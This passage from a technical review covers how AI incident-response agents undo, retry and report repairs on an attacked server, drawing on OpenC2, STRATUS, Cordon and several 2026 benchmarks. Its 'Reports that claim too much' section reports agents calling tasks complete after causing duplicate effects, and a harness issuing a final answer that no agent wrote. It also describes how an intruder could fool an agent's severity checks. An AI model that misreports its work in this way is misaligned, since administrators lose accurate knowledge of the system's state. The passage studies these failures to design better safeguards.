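The OpenSSH installation succeeded only after one change to the package, and that change matters a great deal for security updates. Normally the package tells the running OpenSSH service to stop, waits until it has stopped, and starts the new version. TxOS holds back messages to outside programs until the commit, which comes only after the installer has finished, so the installer would have waited forever for the service to stop. The researchers therefore removed the restart from the package. In practice someone would have to restart the service after the commit, and if the new version then failed to start, the transaction could no longer be aborted.

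The same delay applies to an order to end a program, so malware would keep running until the commit. Transactions also can't include network connections, restarting the machine or loading new parts of the kernel. TxOS supported 150 of Linux's 303 system calls, 14 of them only in part. An abort also removes any log entries written inside the transaction, so Porter and colleagues suggest that programs may need to exempt their logs. This exemption is essential for a response agent, because a failed repair would otherwise erase the record of what the agent had tried.

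TxOS remained a research system. OSCAR Lab, which hosts the project, calls it a proof of concept and offers its source code, a modified Linux kernel from 2007. The measurements suggest that speed was not the main obstacle to wider use. To add transactions, the researchers wrote about 8,600 lines of code and made small changes to about 14,000 more, and half of the system calls were still missing. An agent on an ordinary server today has to use separate tools for each kind of change.

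### Changes that undo themselves

An agent that edits firewall rules or network settings may cut its own connection. A remote administrator then can't send the command that would fix the problem. An LLM agent may also lose access to its model, because the program on the server often sends requests to a model running elsewhere.

Network engineers faced this problem long before LLM agents existed, and many routers offer a timed commit to deal with it. The engineer applies the new settings and the router starts a timer of, say, ten minutes. If the engineer can still connect and confirms the change in that time, the settings become permanent. Otherwise the router restores the old settings automatically, without having to diagnose what went wrong.

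NixOS has a similar test command, which activates a new configuration without making it the startup default, so a restart brings back the old one. An agent could schedule a restart for ten minutes later, activate the new settings, and cancel the restart once a management computer had connected. On Windows, an agent could save the firewall rules, schedule a task to restore them, apply the change, and delete the task after the same check.

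The timer must run on the machine itself, since a command to restore the settings may never reach it over a broken connection. The test should use a new connection, because one that is already open may keep working under a rule that blocks all new ones. If the rule that blocks the attacker's address expires because a confirmation got lost, the theft resumes. It would be better to keep that narrow rule in force and put a timer only on broader changes, such as cutting the server off from everything except the management computer.

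### Repairing the invoice server

After reading the security log to find the attacker's address and session, an agent could plan the repair in six steps with these tools. It would block the address first, because that is quick and stops the known outgoing traffic. It would disable the account before ending the session, so the attacker couldn't sign in again from another address.

| Step | Precondition | Saved state | Action | Check | Undo |
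|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attacker's address | No customer or management computer uses it | Existing firewall rules | Add one blocking rule | Traffic to the address has stopped | Delete that rule |
| 2. "invoices" account | It is enabled, and someone has accepted late invoices | Its status and groups | Disable it | Read the status again | Set a new password, update the invoice job, enable the account |
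| 3. Program and session | Program's location and start time match the alarm | Copy of its memory, if needed as evidence | End both | Neither has returned after a minute | None |
| 4. Startup entry | It still points to the malicious file | Its name, type and contents | Delete it in a registry transaction | Commit succeeded and the entry is gone | Write it back |
| 5. Program file | The locked copy matches the original | Locked copy and file permissions | Delete the original | The file is gone | Copy it back |
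| 6. Update | Enough disk space; installer rollback is on | Old version's installer; list of running services | Install the update | New version is present; services run; a test invoice works | Install the old version, which reopens the flaw |

The agent checks each step's preconditions immediately before the step, because the machine may have changed since the agent made the plan. Some undo entries exist only in case the agent was wrong. For example, someone would restore the suspected malware's startup entry only if it turned out to belong to a legitimate program.

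Suppose the first five steps are complete by 1:40 a.m. and the update is a Windows Installer package of 20 files. A custom action stops the database service that the invoicing program uses. The installer then replaces 12 files. Meanwhile, the nightly backup starts and fills the disk, leaving no room for the thirteenth file, although there was enough space when the agent checked.

The installer runs its rollback script and puts the 12 old files back. But the package has no rollback action to restart the database, so the database stays off. The installer finishes with an error code. An agent that took "failed and rolled back" to mean the server was back in its earlier state would leave the company with a server that can't produce invoices under any account.

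The check in step 6 detects this. The agent compares the machine with its saved state and finds that the old version is in place, as it should be after a rollback, but the database is missing from the list of running services. It starts the database and tests it, which completes the server's return to its condition at 1:40.

Steps 1 to 5 stay in effect, but the flaw is still unpatched, and another attacker could use it from a different address. The agent can wait for the backup to finish, check the space again and retry the update once. If the retry also fails, the agent can limit the vulnerable program to connections from inside the company, using a rule that expires on a timer in case it is too broad, and leave the rest to an administrator.

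A power cut during step 6 would be harder to handle, because the agent would stop too. Microsoft advises that a script that must continue after a restart should have Windows start it again and should keep its own record of progress, for example in a file. The agent would write "step 6 started" to the disk before running the installer and "step 6 finished" after the check. If it restarts and finds only the first line, the update may be complete, half done or not begun, so the agent has to inspect the version, the files and the services before doing anything else.

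## How a failed or uncertain action is reported back

An administrator who reads about a failed repair in the morning needs to know what state the server is in, and an error code rarely gives enough detail. The agent in the NATO design must also report why an action failed. In the example from Kott and colleagues, it cannot delete a file because the file does not exist or is protected. On the invoice server, these reasons call for different responses. If the malicious file does not exist, someone may have already removed it or the malware may have moved, so the agent should search for it. If the file is protected, it is still there and the agent needs another way to delete it.

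The agent also monitors the execution and effects of its actions. Execution monitoring checks whether each action ran as planned. Effects monitoring checks what changed on the machine, including its data, its access rights and the software that the action should have affected. Both are necessary. After the failed update, for example, only effects monitoring showed that the database was off. If an action's status is anything other than "done", or a change is unsatisfactory, the agent adjusts its plan. If it cannot do so for technical or security reasons, it turns to other agents, the command centre or a person.

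In an example from Kott and colleagues, an application behaves suspiciously and the agent asks the command centre whether to delete it. If the centre sends an authenticated order to uninstall it, the agent checks whether it has the necessary permissions and answers "will do" or "cannot do", with a reason if it refuses. After "will do", it checks what else depends on the application, makes a plan and carries it out. Then it reports success, or failure with a reason. If the centre never replies, the agent decides for itself whether to delete the application.

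The early "will do" is useful because the centre then knows that the agent accepted the order, even if it hears nothing more. But the final report allows only success or failure, so the agent cannot report a half-finished plan or an action whose result it does not know. The design also sets no time limit for the centre's reply. If the reply arrives after the agent has begun to act alone, the agent and the centre may work against each other. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, later called for a clear protocol for handing responsibility back and forth, and for rules to prevent interference when both are active.

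### What OpenC2 can carry

The standards organisation OASIS publishes OpenC2, the command language suggested in the NATO design. It released the current draft of version 2.0 in May 2024. According to the OpenC2 technical committee's publication history, the last version the committee approved as complete was 1.0, in November 2019, and none of its documents has become a full OASIS standard.

An OpenC2 command combines one action with one type of target. There are 20 actions, including "deny", "contain", "stop", "update", "delete" and "restore". A target may be a file, a running program, a device or a range of network addresses. The sender can add arguments such as a start time, stop time or duration, so a single command can block an attacker's address for 24 hours. Without a time argument, the command takes effect immediately and doesn't expire. The basic list of targets does not include user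 accounts or registry entries, but extensions for particular kinds of security tools can add them.

The receiving device answers with a code:

| Code | Meaning | Possible case on the invoice server |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Accepted but not finished | The update is still installing |
| 200 | Succeeded | The firewall now blocks the address |
| 400 | The command itself seems faulty | The address has too many digits |
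| 401 | Valid credentials are missing or refused | The agent's credentials have expired |
| 403 | Understood, but the device refuses to authorise it | The agent may not delete that file |
| 404 | Nothing matches the command | The malicious file has gone |
| 500 | An unexpected condition prevented it | The disk filled up during the update |
| 501 | The device lacks this function | The firewall cannot install updates |
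| 503 | Temporarily overloaded or under maintenance | The update service is restarting |

The sender can ask for an acknowledgement, the current status, the final result or no answer. If it asks for no answer, the device should stay silent after a success and report only errors. Silence could then mean that the command worked, the command never arrived, or the error message got lost. A response agent should therefore always ask for the final result, which is also the default.

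None of this makes an action all-or-nothing. If an update fails, code 500 does not show whether the device changed any files before it stopped. The device can add a free-text explanation, but no standard code means "partly done" or "unknown". The "restore" and "cancel" actions only tell the device what to do, so it must already have a checkpoint to restore or a way to cancel. OASIS has left room for lists or bundles of commands, but in the current draft each request contains one command.

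OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) describes the language as "necessary but insufficient" for a coordinated response, and the language's designers never promised the guarantee the NATO group wanted from it.

CACAO, another OASIS language, joins separate commands into a plan. OASIS describes it as a common format for security playbooks, which are written response procedures that organisations can share. A playbook step can contain an OpenC2 command, and the author can specify which step follows a success and which follows a failure. After the update, the success branch might produce a test invoice, while the failure branch might check the database. As with a saga, the playbook undoes something only if its author has written the steps for it. Neither branch covers an unknown result, so a careful author would start the failure branch by checking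 the machine. Otherwise, the playbook might repeat a step that had worked.

### Why a timeout is not a failure

An outcome is uncertain when the agent does not know whether its action took effect, usually because of a timeout. Suppose the agent asks a separate management server to restart the database and hears nothing for 30 seconds. Li (2026) points out in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that the same timeout can have several explanations. The request may never have run, it may have run but the answer got lost, or it may still be on its way and run later. If the request covered several items, the server may have completed only some of them.

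In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) give two conditions, either of which justifies a retry. Either the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and cannot take effect later, or the receiver guarantees that a repeat will not produce a second effect. Without the receiver's guarantee, a retry is justified only if the first attempt is finished and had no effect in every situation consistent with what the agent has seen.

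Idempotent actions, such as disabling an account, need no such guarantee. For others, the agent can attach an idempotency key, a unique label that it sends with the first attempt and again with each retry. The receiver remembers the key and returns the original result instead of acting twice, which engineers call deduplication. The protection lasts only as long as the receiver remembers the key, which in the contract that Liu and colleagues tested was 24 hours. Their scoring shows how many times the action takes effect in each case:

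| Agent's choice | First request never ran | First request still on its way | First request ran, but a check shows old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An OpenC2 command that asks for an answer must carry an identifier, whose stated purpose is to match answers to commands. To make it work as such a key, the device maker would have to add a rule that a repeated identifier does not trigger a second action.

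Even an idempotent action can do harm if it arrives late. Suppose the agent's order to disable the "invoices" account gets stuck in a queue. An administrator sets a new password and enables the account, and then the old order arrives and disables it again. The receiver can prevent this by refusing any order based on an out-of-date reading of the account.

Checking the real state before a retry is much better than retrying blindly, because it reveals the cases in which only the answer got lost. But Li proves that it cannot settle every case. Suppose an action is not idempotent and has no key, and the agent is certain to finish the job within ten minutes whenever the first request never ran. The agent must then send the request again within those ten minutes. If the first request is merely slow and will run after fifteen minutes, the agent observes the same things up to the retry, so it sends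 the second request here too, and both take effect. Waiting longer helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a layer of software between an LLM agent and its tools. After an unclear answer, the layer waits, checks the real state and repeats the call only if the intended effect is missing. The researchers ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model 300 times on two simulated office tasks. In one, it had to activate a customer's record and send exactly one welcome message; in the other, it had to record an invoice. They injected timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts with other writers at three levels of frequency. These are the shares of runs in which the agent did something twice:

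| Task | Fault level | Blind retry | Check before retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 runs. The researchers told the blind-retry agent not to check anything and not to use keys, so the comparison is better evidence of the harm of blind retry than of what an agent would do without those instructions. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check, because in a separate test a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full version, completing 80% of tasks against 72% and producing duplicates in 20% of runs against 28%.

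A flaw in the published procedure causes it to return "failure" to the agent when the last check is inconclusive. The check can return "unknown", but the procedure as a whole can return only success or failure. An administrator who trusted that answer might repeat an action that had already worked.

Li ran a much larger experiment, with 25,930 runs, nine recent models and six simulated services for jobs such as charging customers, sending email and deploying software. A hidden record showed what had really happened. When only the answer got lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first and produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs. They produced duplicates in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice, a fault that gives the sender no error to react to.

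Waiting worked well when delays were short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got the action done exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait achieved only 84%, and the average run took about 50 minutes. Keys attached automatically by software reached 94% in a minute and a half. An agent responding to an attack can seldom wait 50 minutes, so keys are the better choice wherever the receiving service accepts them.

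When Li changed every service to accept keys, the models attached them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining problems arose when the first attempt had no key or when the agent generated a new one for the retry. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, keys are fragile in these systems because the model writes each request afresh, so a key calculated from the wording of the first request may not match the second. The surrounding software should create one key for each intended action and store it on disk before sending anything.

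A careless label can also mislead a model. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, a valid key and a useless one. Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when they labelled the useless one "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when they labelled it "Alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

In Li's tests, agents did worse with a misleading check than with no check. When they could read back the result, they duplicated about 30% of the actions that were unsafe to repeat, compared with 13% when they could not, because then they usually asked a human operator. If a check cannot detect requests still in transit, an agent that finds nothing should report "not visible yet" rather than conclude that nothing happened.

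These experiments used office and business tools, whereas most repairs on the invoice server set something to a fixed state and are safe to repeat. The results apply most directly to repairs that are not safe to repeat, such as restarting a service, creating an account or running an installer with custom actions.

### Reports that claim too much

Agents often failed to mention the harm they had done. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, so an administrator reading the report would have had no reason to look further.

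Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent LLM systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The runs were all failures and an AI model labelled them, so these percentages do not describe agents in general, but they suggest that the information needed for an accurate report is often available. For example, Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files after it mistook a failed attempt to create a folder for a successful one.

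The software around the model can also produce a false report. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter stopped the lead agent and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A response agent would be safer if ordinary software filled in the status of each action from the checks and the log. The model could then explain the results, but it should not be able to change "unknown" to "done".

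### How long an undo stays possible

A report should also tell the administrator which effects are still reversible, and for how long. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command line that accepts ordinary language, proposes a way for outside services to supply this information. On the user's own machine, NaSh would list every file that a command added, deleted or changed. For outside services, the developer would write an undo routine for each call where possible, and each response would include an "undo context" with the information needed to start the undo and any limits on it. One service might accept an undo only for an hour, another might reverse an action without refunding the payment, and some could offer no undo at all.

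If one service calls others, it combines their undo contexts, for instance by passing on the earliest deadline. Suppose the agent asks a management service to disable the "invoices" account and install the update. The account must be working again by 2 a.m. for the invoices to go out on time, while the old version of the program stays available for 30 days. The combined deadline is 2 a.m., which is correct for reversing both actions but doesn't show that the update can still be reversed for weeks. The report should therefore keep a separate deadline for each action.

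Gyawali and colleagues propose undo contexts for future services but have not tested them. The context arrives with the response, so if the response is lost, the agent loses the undo information just when it is unsure what happened. The service should therefore let the agent request the context again, using the key of the original call. An undo context also describes only what is technically possible, so the administrator would not learn from it that going back to the old version reopens the flaw.

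### A failure report for the invoice server

Suppose the agent has carried out the first five steps of its repair plan, but the update has failed twice. It has also sent a request to the company firewall, a separate device, to block the attacker's address for the whole network, and has received no response. At 2:15 a.m., it could send the on-call administrator the following report.

Summary: The known outgoing traffic has stopped. The server still has the flaw that exposed the password, and tonight's invoices have not gone out.

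| Attempted | Took effect | Undone or still reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Block the attacker's address on the server | Yes; no traffic to it since 1:31 | Reversible at any time |
| Disable the "invoices" account | Yes; a second reading confirms it | Reversible, but only with a new password |
| End the malicious program and the attacker's session | Yes; neither has returned | Not reversible |
| Delete the startup entry and the program file | Yes; both have gone | Reversible from saved copies |
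| Install the update, at 1:42 and 2:04 | No; the disk was full both times | The installer put the old files back; the agent restarted the database, which works |
| Limit the vulnerable program to connections from inside the company | Yes, until 8:00 | Ends automatically |
| Block the attacker's address on the company firewall | Unknown; no answer to the order or to two later queries | Unknown |

Still unknown:

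- Whether the company firewall received the order. It may still carry it out later.
- How many customer files left the server before 1:31, and whether the attacker has reached other machines.

Decisions for a person:

- Before 8:00, free some disk space and approve another attempt at the update, or extend the limit on outside connections.
- Look at the company firewall directly and add the rule by hand if it is missing.
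- Choose when to send the invoices. The account needs a new password before anyone enables it.
- Decide whether to warn customers now or wait until someone has established which files the attacker took.

If nobody replies by 7:45, the agent will extend the limit on outside connections until noon and call the second administrator on the list.

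## Experiments with agents that can undo their own changes

A record of which changes can still be undone helps the administrator who reads the report in the morning. The agent could also use it to try a repair, undo it if the server got worse, and try something else.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for such agents in *GoEx*. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, provided they can undo the action or limit the damage. Their software, also called GoEx, runs an agent's actions and has two ways to undo them. The model can write a reverse for each action, and for databases and files GoEx tries the action and its reverse in an isolated copy. GoEx can also use database transactions, or Git for files, and only this second method comes with a guarantee. For actions that neither method can undo, such as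 sending an email, GoEx limits which of the user's accounts the agent can reach. Patil and colleagues did not measure how often the design recovered from a mistake.

Measurements of how well agents undo their own changes are still rare. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works, of which only 27 offer any kind of rollback. None reports how often recovery worked after an agent's state became corrupted, or what resources it required. These counts are estimates from a selected body of work, but the survey searched specifically for research on rollback, so it probably did not miss a large literature.

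### The no-regression rule in STRATUS

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) state a rule for when an agent must undo its work, and they test the effect of undoing. The STRATUS system repairs cloud services that run on Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running programs across many machines. The faults are ordinary, such as a wrong port number or missing storage. One LLM agent detects the fault, a second diagnoses it and a third repairs it. A fourth component undoes failed repairs by a fixed procedure. Ordinary code decides which component runs next.

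The rule depends on a severity score:

severity = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

*A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive. With weights of 1, 3 and 5, for example, four alerts, two broken commitments and one unhealthy machine give a severity of 15. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

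Chen and colleagues make three assumptions:

- One writer at a time: only one agent may change the system at any moment, while the others can only read.
- Faithful undo: undoing a repair restores exactly the state that existed before it began.
- A limit on length: one repair attempt contains at most *K* commands. They set *K* to 20 because success had levelled off after about 15 steps in their trials.

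Each repair attempt is a transaction. The agent records the state of the system, runs its commands and measures severity again. If the system has not crashed and severity is no higher than before, the repair commits. Otherwise the agent aborts and undoes all of it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with these cases:

| Repair | Severity during the attempt | Decision | Severity before and after |
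|---|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a faulty machine | 12, 18, 9 | Commit | 12, 9 |
| Stop a service, upgrade it, start it again | 15, 22, 11 | Commit | 15, 11 |
| The same, but with a faulty new version | 15, 24, 30 | Abort | 15, 15 |

All three repairs make things worse at first, so the agent has to wait until each one is finished before judging it. The other agents see only the final result, shown in the last column, but customers are still affected during the repair because the service is off while the agent upgrades it.

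Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the severity visible between attempts never exceeds its starting level, *b*. Suppose severity is at most *b* at some point, as it is at the start. If the next event is an agent reading something, the system does not change. If it is a repair that commits, the rule ensures that severity has not risen. If it is a repair that aborts, the undo restores the earlier state, whose severity was at most *b*. The limit therefore holds after the next event, and by the same reasoning after every later one.

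The proof assumes that the system does not change while an agent reads it, but on a live system another machine may fail or a person may edit a setting during that time. For an aborted repair, the proof depends entirely on the undo being exact. The proof does not use the limit of *K* commands, but that limit restricts how long other agents must wait for their turn. The rule also commits a repair that leaves severity unchanged, so an edit that achieved nothing can stay in place.

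### The undo stack

Before each change, STRATUS saves the command and the state of the affected object on a stack. To undo an attempt, it reverses the changes from latest to earliest. If the agent has edited the same service twice, STRATUS restores the version between the two edits and then the original.

Kubernetes makes undoing changes fairly easy because it adjusts a system until it matches a description of the desired state. STRATUS saves the old description and reapplies it to undo a change, which restores only what the description covers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside an application, or effects on an outside service, may need separate compensating actions.

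STRATUS blocks commands it cannot undo, such as deleting a namespace (a named group of services), or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Where possible, it has Kubernetes simulate a command before running it. It also blocks commands that open an interactive session. Without this block, 10.5% of the agent's commands would have left it hanging when it used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

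### How much the undo helped

The main test used 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures. Chen and colleagues ran STRATUS with GPT-4o in three versions:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed attempt, then retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

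Retrying without undoing the failed attempt solved only one more problem than a single attempt, while retrying from a clean state solved seven more. This is probably because a failed repair leaves new faults, which the next attempt has to deal with as well as the original one. The best competing agent, which had no undo, solved 6 of the 13 problems with the same model.

Three of the four problems that STRATUS failed to solve involved database users or their permissions, which a response agent often has to change.

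The size of the benefit is uncertain because undo accounts for six problems in a set of 13, and the model dates from August 2024. The results also depended heavily on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The full system solved 69.2% of the problems at a temperature of zero but only 33.3% at 0.8.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems with undo and 9 without it. In eight problems, the agent succeeded by restarting pods, the small units in which Kubernetes runs programs. The benchmark's fault injector did not recognise a restarted pod, so the fault disappeared. Chen and colleagues concede that restarting might not work on a real system, where a wrong setting would still be wrong afterwards. ITBench therefore provides little evidence about undo, and the evidence for undo comes from the 13 AIOpsLab problems.

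### Testing the assumptions

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how often an undo restores the original state. They had the model gpt-oss-120b write 600 changes to an agent's own settings, tools and other parts, each with a procedure for reversing it. They then tried each change and its reversal from many different starting states. Of the 600, 281 passed, 122 did not do their job, and 197 improved the agent but failed the reversal test. For example, an undo that always restores one fixed value fails whenever the old value was different.

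Asking the model to repair its undo procedures in the usual way fixed none of the 197. Most needed commands that the model did not have, such as one to restore a file or one to put a sequence of filters back in order. With a larger set of commands, a program with access to the test answers could recover 191. The model itself then wrote a working undo for 142 of the 143 changes that only the larger set could fix. Engineers therefore have to build into the tools a command that faithfully restores each thing the agent may change.

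The assumption of one writer is easier to satisfy when all the writers belong to the same system. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) studied teams of coding agents working in parallel. In one job, the agents removed an outdated feature from Django, a widely used web framework. Running them one after another caused no errors. Running them in parallel, with a plan based only on which tasks came before others, took about 40% less time, but some agents overwrote others' work or relied on code that had just changed. When the plan also put conflicting changes in order, the job succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential version.

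A company could use the same method for its own response agents, for instance if one manages the servers and another the firewall, but the method cannot put an attacker's changes in order.

### Changing a copy first

STRATUS changes the real system and then decides whether to keep the result, whereas *Cordon* decides before the change reaches the real system. It gives the agent a shadow copy of its files, where only the agent can see its edits. Cordon holds messages, network requests and other outward effects in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. It then either commits the files and releases the effects or discards both.

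Checking a whole task can reveal harm that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the on-call team. Each step is reasonable, but the message may give away the key. Cordon records which results came from which sources, so it can connect the message to the key even if the wording has changed. It can also count the files that a task would delete and stop the task if there are too many.

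The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows with a harmful effect, which they built by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. An agent without protection completed the harmful effect in all 45, while Cordon stopped it each time before commit. Simplified versions of existing defences, also written by the researchers, stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed 5 only after the harm had occurred. Because the researchers designed the system, the cases and the versions of its competitors, the perfect score shows mainly that Cordon does what they intended, and is weak evidence about attacks they did not foresee.

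Rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, which followed five scripted sequences of mistakes with no LLM involved. It left no changes behind, and the task could continue every time. Git's ordinary restore command took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, largely because it ignores files that Git does not track. A more thorough combination of Git commands removed the leftovers but did not restore changed file permissions, and the task could continue in only 12 of 15 trials.

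Cordon takes 4.17 milliseconds to discard a copy that it has not yet committed. This excludes the time it spends copying the working folder before it runs a command, which grows with the size of the folder. Reversing an update on a running server, with its services and data, is a different and much slower job. The prototype runs on macOS and Linux, but the invoice server runs Windows.

Cordon's guarantee does not cover unsupported plugins, outside services that change during the task, side effects it cannot observe, or anything it has already released from the outbox. In these cases, Cordon can only keep records to help with an audit or a compensating action.

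Cordon handles crashes cautiously. If it crashes before the agent has run any commands, it aborts the task automatically. If it crashes partway through the commands, it refers the task to a person because it cannot determine how far they got. After a crash during commit, it compares the saved plan with the files, then finishes the commit if they agree and rolls back if they don't. It resends an outward effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. A response agent could use the same rules after a power cut.

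### Skill at a task and skill at recovery

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers who tested the self-written changes, examines whether an agent that is good at repairs also recovers well when a repair goes wrong. The agent does each task once normally and once with a fault, under otherwise identical conditions. The researchers count recovery only among pairs whose normal run succeeded, so that tasks the agent could not do anyway do not distort the result.

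The main experiment used two small Llama models and 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or updating a database. In the faulty runs, the service made the change but its reply was lost. The models completed 83.5% of the normal runs but recovered in only 46.7% of the faulty runs that counted toward the recovery rate. When the software simply repeated the request, 53.3% of all faulty runs produced a duplicate effect.

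Two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed about 79% of the normal runs, a success rate similar to that of the small models. With simple repetition, however, they recovered in about 21% of cases, compared with 43% for the small models. On this evidence, a company cannot use an agent's record of successful repairs to predict how it will behave when a repair fails.

Recovery depended more on the services than on the choice of model. When the researchers made every service recognise repeated requests, the commercial models recovered in 97.2% of cases, up from 33.2% when only some did.

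The moment of the fault mattered as well. On four tasks that consist of several changes, the commercial models had these recovery rates:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Change made, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Keep a local journal, then repeat | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then repeat if necessary | 77% | 26% | 75% |

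The middle column shows the partial state that an all-or-nothing action is supposed to prevent. Checking first helped in only one of the four tasks, where the agent could see that a new version of a cloud service was already in place and just had to direct users to it. In another task, the interrupted command had left behind a lock file that the agent could not remove. In a third, the check could not detect the half-finished upload. An agent needs both a way to see the partial state and a command that repairs it.

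UndoBench has not yet tested undo. Sah and colleagues left out checkpoints and compensating actions, partly because they could not take a snapshot of a remote service. They also used simulated services, with only one fault in each run.

### Rewinding the agent's memory as well

After an agent returns files to an earlier state, it may still be working from conclusions it drew after that point. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also restores the model's context, which consists of the instructions, earlier outputs and tool results it works from. The software saves a checkpoint of the files and context at every decision. When the agent is stuck, it picks a checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The software then restores both the files and the context and adds the note, so the agent does not have to discover the same mistake again.

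The researchers built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 long engineering tasks adapted from five existing collections. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, which the agent cannot see as a list. After each submission, a program reports the first unmet requirement. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks without rewinding and 87.8% with it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the increase was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. On that benchmark, the model did worse when it started again from the beginning with notes (70.8%) than when it simply continued.

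Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had got stuck and continued each from two identical copies, one with an agent that could rewind and one with an agent that had to carry on. The agent that could rewind recovered in 30% of cases and the other in 8%, so most runs stayed stuck even with rewinding. This is a fairer test of recovery than overall success because both agents started from the same damage.

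Removing one part of AgentRewind at a time gave these success rates on MettleBench:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

The last version, which rewound the agent's context but left the failed changes on the disk, did worse than an agent with no rewind at all. The model was probably relying on false information about the machine. A response agent could make the same mistake if it restarted from an old record of the server, so it should check the server's actual state before it acts.

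In one MettleBench task, an agent cleaning up after a security incident has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and rescue unfinished work that survives only in old, disconnected commits. If it deletes those commits first, the work is lost for good unless a checkpoint was saved, and that checkpoint would also contain the passwords. The clean-up is not complete until someone protects or deletes the checkpoints.

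AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. It cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services, and it does not restore running programs. It also relies on an outside program to identify what is still wrong. An agent on the invoice server would have such a program only for things that can be tested automatically, such as whether the server produces a correct invoice.

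### Where an intruder changes the results

None of these experiments includes an intruder who keeps changing the machine while the agent works, so the findings apply best to repair work after containment, such as installing the update on the invoice server. During repair, the agent can save the old state, limit the number of commands, test the result and undo a failed attempt before trying again. It should also keep a note of why the attempt failed, since AgentRewind did much worse without one.

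These experiments apply less well to the steps that stop the theft. STRATUS took an average of 13.5 minutes to reach its 69.2% success rate, and during a theft each failed attempt gives the attacker more time. Cordon's outbox would hold back the order to block the attacker's address at the company firewall. STRATUS would treat a deleted pod as recoverable because Kubernetes can start a replacement, but any evidence in the old program's memory would be lost.

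The severity score is the greatest difficulty. Suppose that on the invoice server the alert about outgoing traffic adds 1 to the score, a missed invoice run adds 5, and the stolen files add nothing. If the agent disables the account at 1:40 and measures severity a few minutes later, the alert has cleared, severity has fallen from 1 to 0, and the change commits. If it disables the account at 1:58 and measures severity at 2:01, the invoice run has failed and severity has risen to 5. Under the same rule, the agent then has to enable the account again, which lets the attacker back in if the password is unchanged.

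An intruder could also manipulate the score. Switching off the monitoring would remove alerts and make a bad repair look successful. Causing errors just after the agent blocks an address would make a good repair look harmful, leading the agent to remove its own block. The proof does not protect against this, because the intruder is a second writer whom the agent does not control. The intruder may also tamper with the checkpoints or exploit an agent that has just returned to one.

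A security version of the rule would need a separate condition that no commit or undo may give the attacker back access the agent has removed. If the invoicing program stopped working, the agent could then reverse a failed update, but it could not re-enable the account with its old password. Tests of this condition are also missing. *Always-On Agents* found no benchmark in finance, law or security that scores whether an agent can withdraw a credential it granted after the authority for it has lapsed.

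## Rollback when an attacker is on the machine

People usually notice a disk failure or a faulty update quickly, and an engineer can then restore the last checkpoint from before the problem. An intruder, however, tries to stay hidden. The monitoring software raised the alarm at 1:30 a.m., when it detected files leaving the invoice server, but the attacker may have first signed in weeks earlier.

### Choosing a clean checkpoint

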